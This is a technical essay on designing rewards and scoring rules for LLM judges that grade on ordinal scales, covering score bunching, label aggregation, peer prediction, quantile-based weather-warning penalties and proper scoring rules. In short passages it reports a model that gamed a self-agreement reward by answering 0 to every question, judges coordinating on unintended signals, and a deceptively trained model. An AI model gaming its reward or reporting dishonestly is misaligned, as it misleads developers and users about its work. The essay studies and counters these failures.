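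When a judge's scores bunch together, their variance and mean give separate clues to the cause. The ratings from *GUIDE*'s own 7-billion-parameter model had a variance of 0.22, about 15% of the human figure. A judge that honestly reports the mean of its belief always has a smaller variance than the labels, because its reports vary only with the part of the label that it can predict. An honest judge would produce a ratio of 15% if its evidence explained 15% of the variation in the human ratings, which is a correlation of about 0.39 with them. Its reports would also have the same mean as the labels, but this model averaged 5.81 while the human reviewers averaged 5.13. Weak evidence can therefore explain why the model's scores bunch together, but not why they average higher than the reviewers' scores.

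Some judges do not bunch their scores. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 prompted judges for sensitivity to prompt wording. On a five-point coherence task, thirteen used all five grades and twelve used four. This is weak evidence against collapse under training, because nobody had rewarded these judges for matching a set of labels, and a judge may use a grade only rarely. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* discusses earlier findings that model judges avoid the ends of a scale and favour its centre. Base rates would produce that pattern only if the central grades were the most common. In the example above, base rates pull the judge to 4, so bunching at 3 would need another explanation.

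Giving the judge something to compare the item with can improve its evidence. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* attributes generous ratings to the lack of a reference answer, because most responses look strong in isolation. When Whitehouse and colleagues showed an untrained Qwen3-4B two replies side by side instead of one, its macro-F1 rose from 23.1% to 35.5%. Macro-F1 scores the judge on each of the five grades separately and averages the results, so it heavily penalises a judge that collapses to one grade. In the example, a judge that always reported 4 would match 40% of the labels but have a macro-F1 of only 11%.

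### Forcing the grades to match the label histogram

Developers can also counter the bunching directly by rewarding a judge for using each grade about as often as the labels do. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, did this for a judge that compares two answers, most of them in Indian languages. The judge scores the helpfulness of each answer, then gives a rank that shows which answer is better and by how much. It earns 4 points for putting the right answer ahead and loses more points the further its numbers are from the reference labels. Another term adjusts the reward according to how evenly the judge used the ranks across the training batch.

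The balance term cut the total variation distance between the histograms of the judge's ranks and the labels from 0.327 to 0.083, without lowering accuracy. This distance is the share of reports that would have to change for the two histograms to match.

Matching the histogram does not make each grade more likely to be right. In the earlier example with L = 0.12, the evidence is so weak that 4 is always the best response under exact match. To reproduce the label histogram while losing as little accuracy as possible, the judge must instead report the grade its evidence indicates.

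| At L = 0.12 | Gap from the label histogram | Labels matched | Average error in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 4 | 0.60 | 40.0% | 0.80 |
| Reports the indicated grade | 0 | 36.2% | 1.04 |

Among 100 items for which the evidence indicates a 2, about 21 are labeled 2 and 35 are labeled 4. The balanced judge gives all of them a 2. Its histogram is perfect, but if the directive is to report the most probable grade, its report on every one of these items is false. For the judge to report this way, the balance term must add at least 0.144 more reward for a 2 than for a 4, which cancels the base rates' contribution to the belief.

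But when the evidence is a little stronger, balancing barely lowers accuracy. At L = 0.25, a judge that reports the indicated grade matches 45.6% of labels, compared with 45.7% for the best response under exact match and 40% for the best response under half credit. If a developer's reward has caused hedging, a balance term can undo some of it and raise accuracy.

This may have happened in the judge that Raj and colleagues trained. In 78% of its training groups, every sampled output put the same answer ahead, so the 4 points made no difference and only the penalties for distance separated the outputs. Such penalties favour moderate ranks when the judge is unsure. A balance term could then move reports from "slightly better" to "much better" without changing which answer came first, and accuracy would not fall if it counts only that choice. The result shows that balancing can be harmless in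 a judge with good evidence, but not that the new ranks were more probable than the old ones. A developer could test that by checking how often the old and new ranks match the labels on the items whose rank the balance term changed.

The best argument for balancing is that some users need to tell items apart more than they need the most probable grade. At L = 0.12, items with an indicated grade of 5 have an average label of 3.86, and those with an indicated grade of 2 have an average of 3.50. Reporting the indicated grade preserves this small difference, which a judge that always reports 4 would hide. A developer who balances for this reason should tell users that a 2 means "worse than the others" and is not the judge's best guess at the label.

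Matching the histogram after training can move a cluster of ratings from 8 to 6, but another limit is that it can't separate papers that the judge rated the same, except at random. This limit applies to ratings like DeepSeek's, which *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewing, found bunched at 2 and 8, unlike human ratings. *PRAIB* concluded that some models' ratings need normalising or matching to the human distribution before they can replace human ones.

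### What the label measures

A judge's belief is about the label, so changing how the developer makes labels changes the best response even if the judge gets no new information about the item. For example, 60% of raters might give a chatbot's joke a 4 and 40% might give it a 2. Even if the judge estimates this split exactly, its belief about the label depends on how the developer combines the ratings.

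| How the label is made | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Majority vote of three raters | 0.35 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Average of three raters, rounded | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

When each label comes from a single rater, the judge's uncertainty about the label reflects real disagreement among people. A majority vote underrepresents the minority view, and adding voters makes this worse. With eleven raters, the probability that the majority label is 4 rises to 0.75. A judge trained on such labels could truthfully report high confidence in a 4 even though many people would still give the joke a 2. If the label is the rounded average of the ratings, an exact-match reward trains the judge to report 3, which no rater would have given.

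Real datasets mix these methods. Whitehouse and colleagues describe a majority vote among their annotators, but to evaluate judges they use an expert's grade where they have one and the average rating elsewhere. In *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), a model that reviews papers gets a higher reward the closer its score is to the human reviewers' average. Averages vary less than single ratings because individual reviewers' quirks partly cancel, so a judge trained on averages should use the ends of the scale less often than any one reviewer does. A developer who then forced its scores to match the histogram of single ratings would be correcting a difference that comes from averaging the labels.

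Labels from a *teacher*, a stronger model that grades the training items, are cheap and can be more predictable than human labels. Raj and colleagues used Google's Gemini Flash to label their preference data on a seven-point scale, but they have not validated their judge against the preferences of people who speak the Indian languages concerned. If the teacher never gives a 1, the base rate of 1 is zero and nothing in the labels teaches the judge to use that grade. Teachers are also inconsistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* sampled ten ratings per response from each of 12 judge models and found that even the most stable models gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time. A judge trained on one sample per item has to predict both the teacher's usual grade and this noise. Using the most common grade from several samples as the label would remove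 much of the noise, but none of the teacher's consistent biases.

Labels can also come from later events. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a model to rate papers from 1 to 10 according to how often they were later cited. The label is the citation count divided by 5 and capped at 10, so every paper with 50 or more citations gets a 10, and any paper with fewer than 5 gets a label below the lowest rating the model can give. They tested the model on the 1,000 most cited papers in a group that one venue had rejected and another later published. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.681 for a model trained only to imitate human reviews and 0.492 for the human reviewers.

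These figures show that the model learned to predict citations better than reviewers' ratings do. They don't show that it judged the papers better, because nobody had asked the reviewers to predict citations. A reviewer may correctly give a low rating to an unsound paper that becomes popular. The model's ratings also bunched together, averaging 6.48 for the most cited tenth of these papers and 5.37 for the least cited tenth, although the labels ran from 10 down to about 1.2. Weak evidence explains part of this, since nobody can predict citations well from a paper's text. But the model's ratings averaged 6.08 and the labels only about 4.0, so the model was too generous. It may have kept human reviewers' habits, because it started from the imitation model and Rasool and colleagues penalised it for moving far from that model.

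### Removing a category that raters dispute

A grade on which raters rarely agree is hard to predict, and developers sometimes remove it. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that checks research reports against lists of criteria. The judge originally rated each criterion as fully satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, for scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Strong models agreed less with one another, and less with human experts, on "partially satisfied" than on the other two classes. The team therefore dropped the middle score and decided partial cases against the report, so a partially satisfied criterion now counts as not satisfied if it describes a desirable feature and as fully satisfied if it describes a fault.

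Merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" gives a clearer signal to the model that writes the reports, but it doesn't remove the judge's uncertainty. Suppose the judge assigns a desirable feature a probability of 0.40 for fully satisfied, 0.35 for partially satisfied and 0.25 for not satisfied. If the judge reports the most probable of the three classes and the developer then converts that label to a binary score, the feature scores 1. If the developer merges the labels before training, the probability of "not fully satisfied" is 0.60 and the feature scores 0. The score in the disputed cases that prompted the change therefore depends on whether the labels are merged before or after the judge chooses the most probable one.

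StepFun also observed that the quality of the criteria often mattered more for agreement with human experts than the strength of the judge model. Another remedy may therefore be to define the middle class more clearly, or to split a vague criterion into several yes-or-no criteria. Either could make the labels more predictable while preserving the distinction between a partial success and a failure.

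### Predicting the rater is not the same as assessing the item

Even a perfect reward elicits only the judge's prediction of the label. This prediction matches the judge's own assessment if the judge would label the item the same way, but the two can differ when the judge notices something the labellers miss.

Suppose a chatbot's proof contains a convincing but false step, and the judge is 90% sure that the step is false, in which case the proof deserves a 1. Only one annotator in five would notice the error, and the rest would give the proof a 4. The judge therefore expects the label to be a 1 with probability 0.18 and a 4 with probability 0.82. Its best response under an exact-match reward is 4, and a proper scoring rule would lead it to report an 82% probability for the 4. Both reports are honest predictions of the annotator's label, but a user who takes the 4 as the judge's opinion of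 the proof will be badly misled.

Better labels reduce this problem because they bring the annotators' likely grade closer to the judge's own. An expert who checks every step would give the proof a 1 much more often, so the judge's best response would move toward 1. Asking for "your own view" in the prompt would not help if the developer still scored the answer against the same annotators' labels. The developer could ask for both the annotators' likely grade and the judge's own, but could score only the first against the labels.

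### Scoring reports when no label exists

*Peer prediction* is a family of methods that reward people or models for a report based on how it relates to other participants' reports. These methods need no label for the item, so they might seem to offer a way to score the judge's own assessment.

The simplest form of peer prediction rewards two judges when they agree. Each does best by reporting what the other will probably report, and both can get the maximum reward by giving every item a 4 without reading any of them. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) discusses a proof by Jurca and Faltings for the case where two participants each report one of two possible answers on a single item. In that case, any scheme that makes truth-telling an equilibrium also has an equilibrium in which the participants ignore the item and get a higher reward.

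Language models have ended up giving the same answer to unrelated questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science questions with a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. After 846 steps, it answered 0 to unrelated problems and received full reward, even though its written reasoning had reached the correct answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis in which this kind of reward drives a model to give the same answer to every question.

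Later schemes compare agreement across several items. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme gives a judge 1 point if it agrees with a peer on the same item, and subtracts 1 point if its report on a second item agrees with the peer's report on a third. Two judges that always report 4 each receive 1 − 1 = 0. In the base-rate example, two judges that follow independent evidence of strength L receive 0.725L² on average, which is small but positive at L = 0.12, about 0.01 per item. Like histogram balancing, the scheme subtracts the agreement that the base rates alone would produce, so it rewards even a judge with weak evidence for reporting what that evidence indicates.

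Shnayder and colleagues show that the scheme is reliable only if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely for the peer. Ordered grades often break this condition, because a judge that sees a 4 has reason to expect that its peer will see a 4 or a 5. Two judges can then earn more by merging those grades. The team found that the grades students gave one another's work on a large online course platform also broke the condition. The team's alternative counts two reports as agreeing if the grades tend to occur together. No strategy then earns more than truthful reporting, and ignoring the items earns strictly less. But some other strategies can earn as much as truthful reporting. For example, if 4 and 5 tend to occur with the same grades, a judge loses nothing by reporting one for the other.

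Peer prediction also can't establish what the grades mean. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, point out that participants can always relabel what they see. If every judge swapped 1 and 5, their pattern of agreement would stay the same, so the designer needs outside knowledge to tell which grade is which.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied the idea to language models that answer questions. They reward an answer for how much it helps a separate model, the "expert", predict other participants' answers. They used this reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive, and it recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Their main theorem assumes that all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed.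 A second theorem relaxes this assumption if there are many varied participants and experts.

This offers some hope for the judge that found the false step. Qiu and colleagues note that an informed participant can help an expert predict less informed ones, because someone who solves a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But a bare grade of 1 gives the expert little help in predicting peers who all missed the error, and peers trained on similar data may well miss the same errors. They may also agree for a bad reason, such as a shared preference for long answers. Shnayder and colleagues cite work by Gao and others showing that coordinating on such an unintended signal can earn a higher reward than reporting the truth. Gao and others suggest checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth, which again requires some labels that the developer can trust.

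## Distance-based rewards for a single score: median, mean and fixed-risk grades

After settling what the labels measure, a developer still has to choose which summary of the judge's belief to ask for and find a reward that is consistent with it. The median and the mean each have a simple consistent reward, based on a penalty that keeps growing with distance instead of stopping at a cut-off. Subtracting the penalty from a constant gives a reward with the same best report.

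### Linear penalties give the median, squared penalties the mean

Suppose the judge loses one point for each grade between its report and the label. Let F(a) be the probability that the label is a or lower. Raising the report from a to a + 1 costs one more point if the label is a or lower, and saves one point if the label is higher. The expected penalty therefore changes by

F(a) − [1 − F(a)] = 2F(a) − 1.

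This is negative as long as F(a) is below one half, so the judge gains by raising its report until it reaches the median, the lowest grade at which F(a) is at least one half. For the medical answer with the doubtful dose, the best report is 2. F(1) is 0.45, so moving from 1 to 2 lowers the expected penalty from 0.85 to 0.75. F(2) is 0.75, so moving on to 3 would raise the expected penalty to 1.25.

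If the penalty is the square of the distance, and the belief has mean μ, the expected penalty for reporting a is

(a − μ)² + the variance of the belief.

The judge's report doesn't affect the variance, so the best report is the one closest to μ. For the doubtful dose, a judge that can report decimals would give 1.85, and one limited to whole numbers would give 2. Gneiting recounts a 1971 theorem by Savage that squared error is, apart from a constant factor, the only penalty that depends only on the error and is consistent for the mean.

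The two penalties agree on the doubtful dose, but in other cases they can differ by several grades. If a judge assigns a 60% probability that a proof fails and deserves a 1, and a 40% probability that it deserves a 5, its median is 1 and its mean is 2.6. The linear penalty then leads it to report a 1, while the squared penalty leads it to report a 3, even though it assigns zero probability to the annotators having given a 3.

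### Unequal penalties give a quantile

Many users care more about one direction of error than the other. A clinic that withholds bad medical answers may mind a grade that is too high much more than one that is too low. Let each grade of underscoring cost α and each grade of overscoring cost 1 − α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Raising the report from a to a + 1 now changes the expected penalty by

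(1 − α) F(a) − α [1 − F(a)] = F(a) − α.

The judge does best by reporting the lowest grade a for which F(a) is at least α. This grade is called the *α-quantile*, and it is the median when α = 0.5. The table applies three values of α to the doubtful dose and to the answer that relied on an untraceable study, for which the judge's belief was (0.32, 0.10, 0.10, 0.22, 0.26).

| Relative cost of errors | α | Doubtful dose | Untraceable study |
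|---|---|---|---|
| Overscoring three times as bad | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Both equally bad | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
| Underscoring four times as bad | 0.80 | 3 | 5 |

The judge gives the answer with the doubtful dose a 1 for any α up to 0.45, so the clinic would catch it even if it considered overscoring only about 1.2 times as bad as underscoring. With half credit for near misses, the judge gave the same answer a 2 and the clinic let it through.

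### Why quantiles survive relabelling and the mean does not

Like the median, every quantile is unaffected by the spacing of the grades, because spacing doesn't change which labels count as "this grade or lower". According to Gneiting, the consistent penalties for a quantile are, under mild conditions, exactly those that become linear after an increasing function stretches or squeezes the scale. A developer could therefore make the penalty for confusing a 1 with a 2 four times as large as the penalty for confusing a 4 with a 5 without changing the best report.

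The mean does depend on the spacing between grades, and so does the best report under a squared penalty. If a 5 stood for a quality of 10, the mean for the untraceable study would rise from 3.00 to 4.30, and the best report from 3 to 4. A developer who uses a squared penalty on the grades 1 to 5 assumes that the steps between them are equal. That is reasonable when people will add or average the grades, because doing so already treats the steps as equal. It is harder to defend when the grades only name descriptions in a rubric.

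### When to ask for the mode

The mode is the right grade to ask for when every wrong grade does the same harm. For example, if each grade sends an item to a different team, any wrong grade wastes one team's time, however far it is from the correct one. Equal harm is unusual for ordered grades. *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (Gneiting, 2017) quotes Hand's remark that treating all errors alike "is rarely what users of classification methods really want".

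The same paper proves that on a finite scale, the exact-match reward is the only one that always makes the mode the best report, apart from rescaling and adding amounts that depend only on the label. When 1 and 2 are the leading candidates, the choice between them can depend only on p(1) and p(2), so both reports must get the same reward when the label is 3. The same argument applies to every other pair, so all wrong grades get the same reward for a given label. Subtracting that amount leaves only a bonus for each correct grade, and the expected reward of grade a is then p(a) times its bonus. The mode maximizes this for every belief only if all the bonuses are equal.

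Even a small credit for near misses therefore means that, for some beliefs, reporting the mode no longer maximizes expected reward. If a near miss earns 0.1 and the judge assigns probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 to grades 1, 2 and 3, the expected reward is 0.394 for reporting 1, the mode, and 0.406 for reporting 2.

Gneiting wrote in 2010 that he did not know whether any reward could elicit the mode for continuous outcomes. Heinrich's proof, mentioned earlier, showed that none can if beliefs may take any shape, but it relied on beliefs with tall, narrow spikes containing almost no probability. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) showed in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that no reward can elicit the mode even if every belief is a smooth curve with a single peak.

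Their argument starts from a belief spread evenly between 2 and 4. Adding a slight bump at 2.5 makes 2.5 the mode, and adding it at 3.5 instead makes 3.5 the mode. A consistent reward function would have to give 2.5 a higher expected reward than 3.5 in the first case and a lower one in the second, however slight the bump. When the bump vanishes, the two reports must therefore have the same expected reward. Repeating this on other intervals shows that the reward could not depend on the report at all. A developer whose labels are averages of many ratings should therefore ask for the median or the mean, or use a tolerance reward and ask for the modal interval.

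### A framework from weather warnings

Weather services also have to turn a set of probabilities into one of a few ordered categories. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2022) presents a family of penalties for this purpose, the FIxed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) framework, developed at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology.

They wanted to replace measures that reward strange behaviour. The Bureau's annual targets for fire weather warnings were to detect at least 70% of events and to keep false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. Late in the year, a forecaster who had comfortably met the first target but was missing the second would do best to warn only when almost certain of a fire hazard.

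Another family, the *equitable* scores, gives every constant forecast the same expected score, which may appeal to a developer worried about score collapse. But with two categories, the equitable score that Taggart and colleagues examine leads forecasters to warn whenever the event's probability exceeds its base rate. If 5% of medical answers were dangerous, a judge trained with this reward would flag any answer with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous.

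In the FIRM framework, the designer of a warning service specifies the boundaries between the categories, a weight for each boundary, and a *risk parameter* α. A service for wind at sea might have boundaries at 25, 34 and 48 knots, with twice as much weight on the last. If the forecast is below a boundary and the outcome is above it, the forecast is a *miss* at that boundary, and the penalty is α times the weight. The reverse is a *false alarm*, with a penalty of 1 − α times the weight. A forecast that is wrong by several categories incurs the penalty for every boundary in between.

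In the team's rainfall example, the boundaries are 50 and 100 mm, their weights are 1 and 4, and α is 0.75. Issuing no warning before more than 100 mm of rain carries a penalty of 0.75 × (1 + 4) = 3.75. Warning of more than 100 mm when less than 50 mm falls carries a penalty of 0.25 × (1 + 4) = 1.25. The forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by choosing the highest category for which the probability of that category or a higher one exceeds 1 − α, here 25%.

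This directive is equivalent to reporting the α-quantile, by the same proof given above for unequal penalties. Moving the forecast up across a boundary changes the expected penalty by the boundary's weight times (F − α), where F is the probability that the outcome lies below the boundary. The weight affects the size of this change but not its sign. F never decreases from one boundary to the next, so once a move up fails to reduce the expected penalty, no further move up will reduce it.

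Taggart and colleagues tested the framework on two years of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. An automated system and the official forecast, which meteorologists edit by hand, did not differ significantly in average penalty. But misses accounted for 87% of the automated system's penalty and only 49% of the official forecast's. The official forecast did best when the team used its 0.66-quantile instead of its 0.75-quantile, so its probabilities of heavy rain were too high. A developer whose judge states probabilities could check for a bias toward high or low grades in the same way.

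Counting the errors in each direction is a less reliable check. A perfectly calibrated forecaster that warns of a rare event only when its probability reaches 50% will miss more events than it falsely predicts. Similarly, a judge with a median reward may give too few 1s even when it honestly reports its median.

### A fixed-risk reward for a five-grade judge

Suppose the clinic considers overscoring three times as bad as underscoring, so α is 0.25. It gives the boundary between 1 and 2, which it cares about most, a weight of 4 and each of the other three a weight of 1. In each table cell, the first number is the fixed-risk penalty, and the second is the reward the judge loses, compared with an exact match, under half credit for near misses.

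| Report | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | Label 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0.5 | 1.25 / 1 | 1.5 / 1 | 1.75 / 1 |
| 2 | 3 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 | 0.75 / 1 |
| 3 | 3.75 / 1 | 0.75 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 |
| 4 | 4.5 / 1 | 1.5 / 1 | 0.75 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.5 |
| 5 | 5.25 / 1 | 2.25 / 1 | 1.5 / 1 | 0.75 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 |

For the untraceable study, the expected fixed-risk penalty is 1.01 for a report of 1 and at least 1.29 for any other grade, so the best report is 1. Under half credit, it was 4. The clinic can explain the fixed-risk grade to its staff as the highest grade that the answer has more than a 75% chance of reaching, but there is no similarly short explanation for the half-credit grade.

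A developer can test any reward by checking how it changes when the report goes up one grade. For the reward to be consistent for a quantile, this change must depend only on which side of the boundary the label is on. This is because when F(a) equals α exactly, a and a + 1 are both α-quantiles and must have the same expected reward, however the rest of the probability is spread. In the table, raising the report from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the fixed-risk penalty if the label is 1 and removes 1 if the label is higher, so this step meets the condition. Under half credit, the same change reduces the penalty by 0.5 if the label is 2 or 3 but has no effect if it is 4 or 5, so half credit fails the test.

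The framework has a single α for all boundaries, and Taggart and colleagues advise against varying it within a public warning service. Varying it can create contradictory requirements, as the doubtful dose shows. The judge gives a 55% chance that the label is above 1 and a 25% chance that it is above 2. If the clinic wants a grade above 1 only when the first probability is more than 75%, but a grade above 2 whenever the second exceeds 20%, the grade should be both no higher than 1 and higher than 2.

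Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, avoid the conflict by asking for more than one report. In their example of a flood service, a miss is as bad as a false alarm when the river passes 3 metres, three times as bad at 4 metres and four times as bad at 6 metres. The service should therefore warn when the probability of passing these levels reaches 50%, 25% and 20% respectively. For each level, the forecaster picks one of a few probability ranges, and the service issues the most serious warning that any of these answers justifies.

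### Discounting near misses without losing consistency

Taggart and colleagues also offer a version that penalizes near misses less. It requires an outcome that can take fractional values, such as the average of several annotators' ratings, and a *discounting distance*. The penalty at each boundary grows in proportion to how far the outcome lies beyond it, up to the discounting distance, and then stays constant.

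Suppose the boundary between grades 2 and 3 is at 2.5, and the discounting distance is 0.5. If the judge reports 2 and three annotators give 2, 3 and 3, their average of 2.67 is past the boundary by a third of the discounting distance, so the judge incurs a third of the full penalty. If the average is 3.67 instead, the judge incurs the full penalty for the boundary at 2.5 and another third for the one at 3.5. Each further boundary the average crosses adds to the penalty, unlike in ordinary partial credit, which stops counting distance beyond a certain point.

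The best report is the category that contains a *Huber quantile*, a summary that lies between a quantile and a generalized mean. If α is 0.5, a discounting distance near zero gives the median and an unlimited one gives the mean. The squared penalty is a special case. With whole-number labels, boundaries halfway between the grades and no limit on the discounting distance, misses by one, two and three grades receive penalties of 0.5, 2 and 4.5 times α, which are in the ratio 1:4:9.

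If the developer sets the discounting distance to one grade instead, the penalties for those misses are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 times α, so the penalty for a near miss is a third of that for a miss by two grades. With α at 0.5, the judge then gives the untraceable study a 3, which is both its median and its mean. A developer can therefore be lenient about near misses and still have a consistent reward. However, few users know what a Huber quantile is, and measuring distances brings back the assumption about spacing.

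### One grade cannot also say how sure the judge is

Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, worked out which directives a reward can support when the respondent must choose one answer from a list. With three grades, each possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of a 1, a 2 or a 3. A reward divides the triangle into cells, each containing the beliefs for which a particular report is best. The directive also divides the triangle into cells, and a consistent reward exists only if these cells form a *power diagram*.

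To draw a power diagram, choose a point called a *site* for each report and give it a weight. Each belief then belongs to the site with the smallest squared distance from it, after subtracting the weight. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, extend the theorem and give a short proof. For a belief p and a site s, the squared distance is

|p|² − 2 s·p + |s|².

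The first term is the same for every site, so it doesn't affect which site is chosen. The rest is a linear function of the probabilities, as is an expected reward. Every reward therefore produces a power diagram, and a developer can convert any power diagram back into a reward.

The exact-match reward corresponds to sites at the corners with equal weights. On a five-point scale, its cell for grade 4 includes both a judge certain of a 4 and a judge that gives 4 barely more than 20% and spreads the rest evenly over the other grades. Under a squared penalty, the boundaries are parallel, and all beliefs with the same mean fall in the same cell. A judge certain of a 3 and a judge evenly split between 1 and 5 both report 3.

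A developer might use one of the grades to signal doubt. Suppose a report of 3 always earns 0.5, while any other grade earns 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The judge then reports 3 whenever no other grade has more than half the probability, as with the doubtful dose and the untraceable study. But it also reports 3 when it is certain that the answer is mediocre, so users cannot tell whether a 3 means doubt or mediocrity.

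A reward based on one label also cannot elicit a report of just "sure" or "unsure". As Frongillo and Kash explain, if two beliefs lead to the same report, any mixture of them must lead to that report too. A judge certain of a 1 and a judge certain of a 5 would both report "sure", so a judge split evenly between 1 and 5 would also have to report "sure", even though no split between two grades is more uncertain. To communicate confidence, the judge needs more possible reports than there are grades.

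Flat boundaries are necessary for a consistent reward, but they aren't enough. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) shows a flat-sided division of beliefs about sun, rain and snow that no payment can elicit, because the boundaries do not fit together to form a power diagram. The paper also gives a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, for checking whether a proposed division is a power diagram. If it is, the solution gives the sites and weights from which the developer can calculate a reward.

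Collecting several labels for each item loosens the limit, because scoring a report against more than one observation allows much more flexible cells (*Multi-Observation Elicitation*, 2017).

With labels from two annotators, for example, a reward can depend on whether the labels agree, so a judge could receive a higher reward for correctly predicting that they will.

That still differs from the judge's own confidence. Two annotators who both know whether the untraceable study exists would probably give similar grades. The judge could truthfully predict that they will agree closely while having little idea roughly what grades they will give.

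### Announcing the directive or the formula

Human forecasters need to be told the formula or the summary in advance, as Gneiting recommends, to choose a report. For a trained judge, this announcement matters mainly to the people who read the grades.

Announcing the formula suits a developer with one user whose costs are known. The grade is then a decision made on that user's behalf, and someone with different costs should not rely on it. Naming the summary suits a judge with many users, because each can interpret a median without knowing how the developer trained the judge. With a fixed-risk reward, the developer can do both by publishing α along with the directive. Taggart and Wilke add that forecasters should also know the weights in advance, because the weights show where extra effort is most valuable.

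The same advice applies to testing. Gneiting accepts the common recommendation to use several measures of accuracy, provided they are all consistent for the same summary. A developer who reports a judge's exact-match rate, mean absolute error and root mean squared error is testing it for the mode, the median and the mean at once. For the proof that deserves either a 1 or a 5, a report of 1 is best on the first two measures and a report of 3 is best on the third, so a judge can look worse on one of them because it followed its directive. For forecasting competitions, Gneiting advises letting participants submit a separate forecast for each summary. A developer who needs all three summaries could likewise have the judge give three grades.

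## Rewards for a full probability distribution over the grades

If a judge states a probability for every grade, its users can compute the mode, the median and the mean, so the developer no longer has to choose between them. A clinic can read the 0.25-quantile off the report while another user looks up the most probable grade. A single grade can also hide what the judge believes. For the answer that relied on an untraceable study, a median of 3 suggests a mediocre answer, but the full belief of (0.32, 0.10, 0.10, 0.22, 0.26) shows that the judge expects either a very low grade or a high one.

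The judge is now asked to report its belief itself, so the reward has to make an honest report the best response. The most obvious reward, which is the probability the judge gave to the grade that turns out to be the label, fails to do this. For the doubtful dose, the honest report of (0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05, 0) has an expected reward of 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.05² = 0.335, but a report that puts 100% on grade 1 has an expected reward of 0.45, so the judge does best by claiming to be certain. Adding half credit for near misses only changes which grade it claims to be certain of, from 1 to 2. Any reward that rises in proportion to the stated probabilities has this flaw, because the judge gains by moving all its probability to whichever grade has the highest expected credit. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) warns against such "intuitively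 appealing but improper" rules.

### Three strictly proper scores

Three well-known scores avoid the problem. Each is a penalty, so lower is better. In the formulas, q(j) is the probability that the judge states for grade j, and the outcome o(j) is 1 if j is the label and 0 otherwise. Q(k) is the stated probability that the label is k or lower, and O(k) is 1 if the label is k or lower and 0 otherwise.

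- Brier score: Σ (q(j) − o(j))², summed over all five grades
- Logarithmic score: −log₂ q(y), where y is the label
- Ranked probability score (RPS): Σ (Q(k) − O(k))², summed over the boundaries k = 1 to 4

The table gives the expected penalties for the doubtful dose.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest distribution | 0.665 | 1.72 | 0.4825 |
| 20% on every grade | 0.80 | 2.32 | 0.83 |
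| Certain of grade 1 | 1.10 | infinite | 0.85 |
| Certain of grade 2 | 1.40 | infinite | 0.75 |

The honest report has the lowest penalty in every column, but the scores rank the other three reports differently. Under the Brier score, an even spread over the grades has a lower penalty than certainty in any one grade. Under the RPS, certainty in grade 2 has a lower penalty than the even spread, because grade 2 is not far from any plausible label, while the even spread puts 40% of the probability on grades 4 and 5.

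Gneiting and Raftery describe every score of this kind geometrically. Each report's expected reward is a linear function of the judge's belief, so its graph is a flat sheet over the space of beliefs. A reward is strictly proper when every sheet touches the same bowl-shaped (strictly convex) surface from below, at the reported belief. Each sheet lies below the surface everywhere else, so a judge that reports a belief it does not hold gets a lower expected reward. Developers can therefore design their own scores by choosing a strictly convex surface.

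### Why the ranked probability score rewards honesty

The RPS splits the grading task into four yes-or-no questions: is the label at most 1, at most 2, at most 3, at most 4? Take one of them, and suppose the judge believes that the answer is yes with probability F but states Q. Its expected squared error is

F(1 − Q)² + (1 − F)Q² = (Q − F)² + F(1 − F).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only if Q equals F. This squared error is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, counted once instead of separately for "yes" and "no". Adding up the four questions gives the expected RPS:

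Σ (Q(k) − F(k))² + Σ F(k)[1 − F(k)].

The total is lowest only when the judge states its true cumulative probability at every boundary. Subtracting each cumulative probability from the next gives the probability of every grade, so the judge minimizes the total only by reporting the distribution it believes.

For the doubtful dose, the cumulative probabilities are 0.45, 0.75, 0.95 and 1. The second sum is 0.2475 + 0.1875 + 0.0475 + 0 = 0.4825, which is the honest judge's penalty. Reporting a 2 with certainty means giving cumulative probabilities of 0, 1, 1 and 1, which adds 0.45² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.2675 and raises the penalty to 0.75. Reporting a 1 with certainty adds 0.3675 and raises it to 0.85.

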